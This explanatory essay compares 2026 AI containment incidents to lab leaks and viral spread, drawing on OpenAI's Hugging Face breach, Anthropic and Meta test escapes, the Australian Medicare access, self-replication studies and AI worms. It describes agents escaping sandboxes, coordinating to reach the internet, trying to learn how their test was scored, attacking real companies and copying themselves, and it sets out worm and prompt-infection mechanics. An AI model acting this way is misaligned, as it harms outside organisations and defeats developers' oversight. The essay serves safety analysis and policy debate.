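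AI development has less outside oversight than virology. Rasmussen writes that institutions, local authorities, national governments and sometimes international bodies regulate virology. AI developers have mostly set their own rules. According to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, Inglesby said in September 2026 that no US government policy required companies to have frontier models assessed for national-security-level biological risks.

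The description of AI development as gain-of-function research with less supervision is accurate about the supervision. Virology's oversight was weaker in practice than on paper, since US officials sent only four projects for department-level review in the seven and a half years after 2017. But a government could still stop a dangerous experiment by refusing to fund it, whereas the leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers and would keep going without public grants.

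The New Atlantis argues that AI companies that judge the safety of their own models could lose the public's trust as virologists did, whether or not their judgements are correct. For years virologists treated the risks of their research as a technical matter for experts to settle among themselves. After COVID-19 the public stopped trusting them, and politicians made the rules without them.

### Borelli's argument for guardrails

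Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compares AI development to gain-of-function research in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, August 2026). Writing as a layman who uses AI a lot, he argues that experts are again pushing a technology to its limits without knowing where it will lead or properly weighing the downsides. His evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in and the July statement.

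He assumes that gain-of-function research caused COVID-19, which nobody has established. His argument doesn't depend on this, because it only requires that AI development and gain-of-function research both be poorly supervised. Governments may have supervised the research badly even if the virus came from an animal.

His main example fits the gain-of-function label less well than he suggests, and is much better evidence of weak containment. By his account, OpenAI had been prompting the models to "pursue advanced exploitation", so it was testing how well they could hack. Testing an existing ability is more like measuring how easily a natural virus spreads, which the 2017 US definition left out, than making the virus spread more easily.

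Borelli supports the federal ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, but says the government should under no circumstances take "that same extreme approach" to AI. He doesn't fully explain why the two deserve different treatment, though the benefits of AI would be a good reason. He wants the law to require companies to report AI incidents, and he wants an existing order on cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally. He also wants the ability to set a speed limit on AI development, with China agreeing to one too. His comparison best supports compulsory reporting, which would help fill in the accident figures missing from any calculation of AI risk. The case for reporting also doesn't depend on how bad the worst case might be.

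### The dispute over Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, used the term "gain-of-function" literally, for biological research rather than AI development. It described five cases in which scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service had used its Claude models for research that might also help someone make a biological weapon. According to the report, one group was planning gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and another researcher was planning work to adapt bird flu to mammals.

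Anthropic defined gain-of-function research as genetically altering an organism to give it a new or enhanced property, which would include much harmless biology. The two virus projects fit a narrower meaning, since by Anthropic's account both concerned traits that could make a virus more dangerous. The bird flu project falls within both the 2014 and 2025 US definitions. The chikungunya project would have fallen outside the 2014 definition, which covered only influenza, MERS and SARS viruses, but the 2025 definition covers any infectious agent.

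Other people then broadened the term or changed the details of a case. Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) extended it to "dangerous toxins", although Anthropic had not used it for its two toxin cases and toxins can't spread from person to person as a virus does. The 2025 US definition does include toxins, so the broader use has some official backing. Gounder described a third virus project, on the family that includes smallpox, as an attempt to help the viruses evade immune defences. According to Anthropic, that project focused on weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

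Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report already threaten public health somewhere in the world, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A military institute's involvement does not prove anything either, because the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases.

Other experts were more worried. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Klein, who found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning but did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who read the report before its release, thought it offered real-world evidence for fears that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

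These positions are closer than they look, because Koblentz, Klein and Anthropic all accept that the research could have had a peaceful purpose. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. "Gain-of-function" describes what an experiment does to an organism, so an accuser needs other evidence, such as the institution's record and who is paying, to show what the experiment is for.

In October, Rasmussen (2026) turned the comparison back on the AI companies in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, which retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virology. "Lab 1" lets one novel virus after another escape into competitors' buildings and then into the government of Australia, while "Lab 2" boasts of a virus so dangerous that only a few powerful laboratories may know about it. An imaginary member of the public keeps asking why nobody investigates.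 She argues that virologists would never get away with this, yet they are the ones people say can't regulate themselves.

Her satire makes a fair point about double standards. It relies on treating an AI system that breaks into another company's computers as the equivalent of a virus that escapes from a laboratory, but not on AI models and viruses being equally dangerous.

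## Calling AI accidents lab leaks

People who call an AI accident a lab leak mean that a system acted outside the environment meant to contain it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The phrase reminds many listeners of the unresolved dispute over where COVID-19 came from. Older lab leaks are a better comparison because investigators know roughly what went wrong and how far the pathogen spread.

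### Four laboratory releases

Three of the releases in this table are well documented. The fourth, the 1977 influenza, is only suspected.

| Release | What failed | How it came to light | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk (Soviet Union), 1979 | Staff at a military laboratory ran machinery without an exhaust filter, by one insider's account | Doctors saw the deaths at once, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992 | At least 66 deaths |
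| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Researchers worked with virus that they wrongly thought they had killed | A nurse fell ill, and doctors traced her infection to a laboratory worker | 9 cases, 1 death |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright (England), 2007 | Drains probably leaked | Cattle fell ill nearby, and tests matched the virus to a laboratory strain | Infected livestock, mass culling, no human illness |
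| Influenza, worldwide, 1977 (suspected) | Unknown, perhaps a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial | Genetic tests showed a near match with strains from about 1950 | Perhaps 700,000 deaths |

The insider at Sverdlovsk was Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme. He wrote that a worker removed a clogged filter and left a note, but the supervisor did not copy it into the logbook, so the next shift started up without a filter. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak went no further than the wind had carried the spores.

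SARS does pass between people. Two researchers in Beijing caught it separately. One of them, a student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined hundreds of contacts and stopped the outbreak at nine cases, but the announcement came about four weeks after the student fell ill.

At Pirbright, a government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared drains and had argued for years over who should pay to replace them. Britain's safety regulator published its findings five weeks after vets confirmed the first case.

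The 1977 flu is the only one of the four that spread around the world, and nobody has proved that it came from a laboratory. People suspect it did because the virus's genes had barely changed in 27 years. Flu viruses change constantly, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer during that time.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. It could not yet tell whose system it was (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the system as its own models. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards removed.

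OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gives the full account. OpenAI had given the models 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The exercises ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access. Agents (copies of a model, each working on its own exercise) got stuck, found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and looked for help with the test, mainly at Hugging Face.

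OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 agents joined the attack.

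METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They could already produce the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

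The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR did not look into the earlier training runs, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how the company responded. METR took no payment, but it used free credits for OpenAI's models that it valued at roughly $400,000. It also admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

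### What other developers found

The day before OpenAI admitted its part, it described a separate case in which it had paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left them connected to the internet.

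The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but wrongly concluded that it wasn't, partly because it reasoned that a date in 2026 had to be fake. The newest, a research model, stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic is cautious about reading a trend into three cases.

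Meta came next. The company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which Anthropic had also used, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective.

OpenAI's longest known delay in disclosing an incident involved Australia. On 18 June a model in training reached parts of a government statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) explains that the model had been researching the cost of public healthcare, and that anyone may download figures from the service, but the government says the model entered non-public areas.

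According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing old records. It first told the Australian government nearly four weeks later, on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email was sent.

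ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained the company took too long. OpenAI apologised, saying the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

### What harm resulted

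None of these reports describes an injury or a death. At Hugging Face, the agents accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials. They also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

The damage could have been worse. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The agent only simulated commands that could have destroyed something in the company's cloud systems.

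In Anthropic's worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another Anthropic case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Meta's model made changes inside the company it breached, according to a source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

In the Australian case, OpenAI says its model saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister said the model also wrote files to a government server, which forensic investigators were still checking in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records.

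These are only the best-known cases. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers left test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only some of the 44 could count as leaks, since an agent can fake a result without leaving its test environment.

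### How closely the events resemble a leak

"Leak" is too mild a word for OpenAI's case, because pathogens get out passively, while OpenAI's agents searched for ways past their barriers and shared what they found. The Sverdlovsk spores drifted through a vent. The Pirbright virus seeped out of a pipe, and a virus doesn't look for another way out once engineers mend the pipe. At OpenAI, after an outage in early July, security staff closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the system the agents had been using. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day the staff finished rebuilding the system.

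The word "leak" fits the Anthropic and Meta cases better, at least for the first step, because people had left the connection open by mistake. But the models played an active part in what followed. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into.

The comparison exaggerates how AI accidents spread. SARS went from the student to the nurse and from the nurse to five others, and each new patient could infect more people. Hugging Face's servers did not start producing new agents that attacked other companies, and the episode ended within days. The models that did the damage ran on their developers' machines, where staff could switch them off. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself to outside systems.

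The malicious software in the Anthropic case came closest to spreading, since it reached a security firm that the model had not known existed. It stopped when the site distributing the software removed it. Sverdlovsk is the best match among the historical cases, because the release there harmed outsiders and then ended without a chain of infection. But most people who hear "lab leak" will think of a pandemic.

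The closest resemblance is in how the organisations handled information, because in each case somebody knew about a weakness and the work went on. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Similarly, the note about the filter at Sverdlovsk never reached the next shift. At Pirbright, the two organisations knew that the drains were old but had not settled who would fix them.

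Disclosure was late in both fields, but delay does different damage in each. A contagious disease can infect more people each day it goes unreported. If nobody tells the victim of a past break-in, the weakness stays unrepaired and any stolen passwords may still work. The victim may also have no other way of finding out. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, but the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, which strengthens the case for compulsory incident reporting.

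AI companies have sometimes moved quickly. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. After Sverdlovsk, 13 years passed before Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the cause. But Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, when Anthropic's first incident was already about three months old. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback by how long the companies took to notice and by the lack of real-time monitoring of the models.

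### How rare failures add up

A barrier that almost always works will still fail if people rely on it often enough. If each run has a chance *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. The same arithmetic applies to laboratories. At the infection rate in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, 0.2% a year for each laboratory, 500 laboratories would together have a 63% chance of at least one infection each year.

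AI developers can accumulate runs much faster, because a run is only a computer job. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the set of tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The middle row of the table uses Anthropic's record of 6 in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

| Failure rate per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
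| One in 23,500 | 4% | 35% | 99% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A developer needs a failure rate of about one in a million runs, more than 40 times better than Anthropic's record, to keep the chance of any failure across 10,000 runs to 1%.

But real runs are not independent. Four of Anthropic's six came from the same exercise and hit the same company, and errors involving one contractor affected both Anthropic and Meta. At OpenAI, agents that found a way out shared it with others, and 700 ended up in one attack. Failures linked in these ways come in clusters, so at the same average rate, a developer will go longer without any failure and then have several at once. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

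The formula also treats all failures alike, so it gives the chance of a failure of any severity rather than the chance of a disaster. None of the six Anthropic runs came close to being a disaster.

### Rasmussen's satire as a test

Rasmussen's satire, which puts viruses in the place of AI models, can help people notice their own double standards. Readers can change one noun in the story and see whether their reaction changes. If it does, and they can't find a difference between the two cases that justifies the change, they have been holding the two fields to different standards.

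Her imaginary member of the public first asks whether somebody should investigate and check that the laboratory is secure and can safely continue. The substitution is fair here, because this reaction depends only on repeated failures that the laboratory was slow to notice, and the AI cases share these. A regulator with legal powers investigated after Pirbright, whereas OpenAI picked the investigators after Hugging Face and decided what they could see. METR has since asked that outside experts investigating the worst incidents be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

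Then the member of the public worries that people could die if a pandemic virus got out. That fear depends on a virus being contagious and deadly, and the AI systems of 2026 were neither in these incidents. In the satire, the viruses "infected the government of Australia", whereas in the actual incident a model read statistics and file names, and perhaps wrote some files. Rasmussen partly allows for this, since her first escaped virus dies out and the next one makes nobody very sick, but the language of infection still suggests a danger that the events did not pose.

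She also writes that the laboratories are doing nothing to improve biosafety. This is unfair to OpenAI, which says it paused part of the training of its latest models, strengthened its sandboxes and still had its largest planned run of that kind on hold in late August. A critic can fairly object that OpenAI made all of these decisions itself.

Pathogens leaked from regulated sites in Beijing and Pirbright, so outside control does not prevent every accident. Rasmussen's claim that real virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks makes the field's record sound better than it is.

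### An industrial accident

In *Downwind of the Labs*, Rich Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, instead likens the incidents to an accident at a chemical plant whose fumes drift over a town. He argues that governments regulate such plants to protect neighbours who never signed a contract with the owner. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, everyone directly affected had at least chosen to install the product. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to share the risks of OpenAI's tests.

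This description matches the 2026 incidents better than a lab leak does in one respect, because fumes can injure outsiders but don't multiply. A lab leak can also behave like a chemical plume, as the one at Sverdlovsk did. Mogull's comparison shares the lab leak's other weakness, since fumes don't look for gaps in their containment either. He accounts for this by advising people to build barriers on the assumption that the agent is an adversary.

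The two descriptions lead to different remedies. "Lab leak" suggests that a few specialised institutions are doing unusually dangerous work, so the natural responses are stricter containment, outside inspection and perhaps a ban on the riskiest experiments. "Industrial accident" suggests an ordinary business that must manage its hazards and be accountable to its neighbours. Mogull applies the industrial description to any organisation that gives agents passwords and network access, comparing each to a small chemical plant. He wants these organisations to monitor agents independently of the agents' own logs, keep an off switch that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, and plan for damage beyond the organisation itself. He expects governments to impose heavier rules if the industry can't show that it is in control.

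His comparison is stricter about blame than the word "accident" may suggest. A plant owner can owe compensation for harm that nobody intended, so whether OpenAI's agents had bad intentions would matter little to a neighbour with a claim.

### The people who set up the tests

In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, objects to companies presenting AI escapes as something that happened to them. In OpenAI's case, one person had turned down the safety limits, another had designed the sealed environment, and another had given the agents the tool that led them to the internet. She calls each of these a human decision that somebody could have reviewed and prevented.

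OpenAI's later findings support her. When it retested its models with the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT, it found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had switched such monitoring on for these tests.

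OpenAI removed safeguards to measure the most its models could do, which a test with every safeguard in place would not have measured. That is a defense of removing the safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company ran the test without monitoring, or restarted it in July before anyone had understood the earlier warnings.

"Escape" hides these decisions more than the other terms in use, because it presents the AI system as the only one acting. "Lab leak" is somewhat better, since people who hear of a leak tend to ask who ran the laboratory. Siskind's own account supports oversight of particular choices: who may lower a model's safeguards, who checks the sandbox beforehand and who can stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run.

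Blaming people can also go too far. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend, but checking the network connections before each test would not be enough. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company, and METR found OpenAI agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Better-run tests would have kept those models away from other people's computers, but the companies also have to train models to stop if they reach them.

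## Describing AI as something that spreads like a virus

People who say that AI spreads like a virus may mean any of three things, which differ in what spreads and what kind of host it spreads through.

| What spreads | Host | What each new case requires |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model that copies itself | A computer | A way in, and hardware that can run the model |
| A harmful instruction | An AI agent | A message that the agent reads and obeys |
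| An idea or a chatbot persona | A person | Someone who takes it up and passes it on |

Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model could be poor at copying itself and still be very easy to infect with a bad instruction.

### From computer viruses to AI worms

In 1983 Fred Cohen, a student at the University of Southern California, realised that a program that put copies of itself into other programs would spread like a disease. His teacher, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a virus, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* (Kopriva, 2024) traces the word's earlier history back to about 1970. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how Cohen tested the idea by hiding a virus in a new program and announcing the program on a shared computer's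 bulletin board. In each of five trials he gained full control of the system within an hour. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

Cohen found that a few "social" users did most of the sharing, so protecting them would greatly slow a computer virus, and he thought the same might be true of biological diseases. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) he suggested borrowing the mathematics of infectious disease, and he warned that the rest of the system could reinfect a cleaned program. He also proved that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program by inspecting them, although any particular virus can be detected. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector would be wrong either way.

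A virus in Cohen's sense spreads only when someone runs an infected program, whereas a worm spreads across a network by itself. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet by the usual estimate. The worm destroyed no files, but when it reached a computer that was already running a copy, it still installed itself one time in seven. The copies piled up and slowed the machines severely.

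Later worms did more damage. WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, and NotPetya cost more than $10 billion later that year. Each carried a fixed set of break-in methods that its makers had chosen. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a new attack for each machine. By August, headlines such as WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) had applied the older terms "worm" and "virus" to AI itself.

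### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, the average number of new cases per case, has two versions. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) defines the basic number as the average when everyone is susceptible. The effective number is the average at a given moment, after some people have become immune or begun to avoid each other. An outbreak grows while the effective number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

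A simple version for copies of a program is

R = attempts per copy per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days a copy survives

Suppose each copy attacks two computers a day, 10% of the attacks succeed, and defenders take ten days to find and remove a copy. Then R = 2 × 0.10 × 10 = 2, and the number of copies doubles with each generation. If security updates cut the success rate to 4%, R = 2 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.8, and the copies die out. An outbreak that began with 100 copies would produce about 400 more. Removing copies after four days instead of ten would also lower R to 0.8.

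These numbers are invented, but ten days is a realistic survival time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion.

Computing power limits the growth. If only K machines can run the program and N of them already host a copy, some attacks are wasted on occupied machines, and the effective number falls to

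R × (1 − N/K)

Growth stops when this reaches 1, which happens when

N = K × (1 − 1/R)

The table starts with 100 copies. In the last column, only 10,000 machines can run the program.

| Generation | R = 0.8 | R = 2, unlimited machines | R = 2, 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 64 | 400 | 388 |
| 4 | 41 | 1,600 | 1,381 |
| 6 | 26 | 6,400 | 3,628 |
| 8 | 17 | 25,600 | 4,972 |
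| 10 | 11 | 102,400 | 5,000 |

With 10,000 machines, the copies level off at 5,000 and stay at that level as long as they can return to machines that defenders have cleaned.

Estimates of how far AI could spread can be alarming when they ignore the limited supply of targets. Palisade Research, the AI safety group behind the study by Air and colleagues, built a public simulator that assumes an unlimited supply. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models produces 13,000 copies in the simulator within 12 hours. That figure shows how fast copying could go at first, but not where it would stop.

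### Models that copy themselves

The claim that AI systems can copy themselves drew wide attention in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai told two freely available models to copy themselves on the computer they were running on. Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine. The headline of a news report on the study, *AI can now replicate itself*, described this as "a milestone that has experts terrified".

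The task was easier than that headline suggests. Each system had access to its own files and nobody was trying to stop it, so it mainly had to copy files, start programs and fix errors, which are common tasks for AI agents. In one failed trial, the system accidentally shut down its own model. METR's stricter standard for autonomous replication also requires a model to earn money and buy more computing power with it.

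The Fudan group then tested 32 systems, of which 11 could copy themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that success rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters (also called weights). The smallest successful models could run on a personal computer. In the main test, the researchers simply asked the systems to copy themselves. WIRED, however, reported that the 11 did so when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed", which makes it sound as if they had a survival instinct.

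A model's ability to copy itself is separate from its tendency to try. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the skills that copying requires. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously, and thought success in real conditions was unlikely.

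In 2026 models completed the whole sequence, including the break-in. Air and colleagues set up computers with deliberate security flaws and told models to break in and install a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from 6% for a Claude model released nine months earlier. Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore measures skill at installing AI rather than at self-copying. In one run, a single prompt started a chain in which Qwen copied itself to three machines in turn, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes.

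These success rates are a poor guide to the real internet. The researchers named the targets, gave each one a single simple flaw and no other defences, and made sure each had the hardware to run the model. They think finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* likened the test environments to "soft jelly". In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system "a worm with a planner attached", but he thought the speed of improvement was new.

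Guan and colleagues worked around much of the hardware problem. Copies of their worm on weaker devices send queries to a model running on a stronger machine, so only an occasional machine needs to be powerful. The team released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines with common real-world flaws. In 15 week-long runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run and went through about five generations of copies. The team withheld important details to make the worm harder to rebuild. Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not all experts see a reason to panic.

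None of these studies gives a reproduction number for the internet as a whole, but they make a deliberately launched AI worm much more plausible. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the research organisation GovAI asked experts to estimate the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that the ability to build an AI worm became widely available. The sample was small, and GovAI warns that the estimates are highly uncertain.

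An AI system that spreads on its own initiative is a different danger. METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent would have to do everything the Palisade models did, and also find its own targets and stay hidden. A system from a leading developer would first have to get its weights out of the company. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI tracked it as a risk that could delay a release. By May 2026 both companies had stopped using it in these ways, although the measured ability of models to replicate had risen sharply.

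### Instructions that infect other agents

A harmful instruction can spread between AI agents without any model being copied to another machine. One agent reads a message, obeys it and passes it on to other agents it deals with, which do the same. This resembles a biological virus more closely than a self-copying model does, because a virus is a small set of genetic instructions that a cell's own machinery copies. The instruction also doesn't need new hardware that can run a model, since every new host is already running one.

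In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt of this kind that spread between AI email assistants. *AgentWorm* (2026) models the spread of such prompts through a network in which, each cycle, every agent contacts five others and people or software clean 5% of the infected agents. With success rates from the paper's own tests, the reproduction number is between 21 and 32. Epidemiologists usually put measles, one of the most contagious human diseases, at 12 to 18.

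The model assumes that a cleaned agent can catch the instruction again at once, so the outbreak never dies out. It levels off at K × (1 − 1/R), the same formula as for the self-copying program above, with 95% to 97% of agents infected at any time. By the paper's equations, defenders would have to clean roughly 66% to 81% of infected agents every cycle to bring R below 1.

These figures depend heavily on how the agents are connected. The model gives every agent the same number of contacts, while real networks may have a few very busy agents and many that hardly talk to anyone, like the users on Cohen's system. An agent that takes instructions only from its owner would not be infected by a stranger's message. Operators can also redesign agents to ignore such messages, which would permanently lower the chance of success. The study is good evidence that an infection could spread very quickly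 through a badly protected network, but it doesn't show how well protected most networks are.

### Ideas that spread through chatbots

People said that rumours and videos "went viral" long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can give many people the same idea without any contact between them. If a million users get a false belief from one chatbot and none of them passes it on, the reproduction number between users is zero. Epidemiologists call this pattern a common-source outbreak, as when a whole street drinks from the same contaminated well. The remedy is to fix the source, and a developer that hosts its own model can do so by changing the model for every user at once.

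A persona would be contagious in the stricter sense if its users spread it, for example by posting a prompt that makes other people's chatbots behave the same way. To measure how contagious it was, a researcher would have to count the new users each existing user brought in.

The UK AI Security Institute has studied how strongly chatbots affect the people using them. Conversations with larger models changed people's political views more, and extra training in persuasion strengthened the effect but often made the models less accurate. Yet people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up no more misinformed than people who searched the internet. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, so a persona that spread could find a large audience. These results are relevant to how likely a user is to adopt an idea, but they don't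 show how often users pass it on, which the comparison with a virus requires.

### Patches, hardware and planning

Vaccinators have to reach people one at a time, whereas a software company can send a patch to every machine overnight. But many owners don't install it. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before either worm struck.

Patching is also less effective against a worm that can plan. Fixing a flaw stops a worm that relies on it, but Guan and colleagues' worm can look for another. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. Warnings meant for defenders can therefore help the worm attack anyone who is slow to update.

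Still, the headline of Page's article goes too far in claiming that nobody can patch their way out. Defenders can stop the spread without closing every flaw if they lower the chance of success enough to bring the reproduction number below 1, and AI can help them do it. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* that using AI to attack and using it to repair are "mirrors of each other".

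Hardware limits the spread of AI more than that of a biological virus, which can copy itself easily in any suitable cell. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade study takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Few computers on the internet have such chips, and moving files of that size may attract attention. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present.

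This limit is weakening for small models. A worm that runs on hijacked machines costs its owner nothing extra per copy, and small models keep improving. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might soon copy themselves onto smart TVs and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. For now, the models that could spread most easily are not the most capable ones.

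Copies of a model also lack the variety of a natural virus. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that copies its own weights makes a perfect copy, leaving no variation for natural selection to act on. To get around this, the paper explores having a model write the program that trains its successor, but it tests this mainly on models with at most 1.2 million parameters. Perfect copies share the same weaknesses, so a method that stops one may stop them all.

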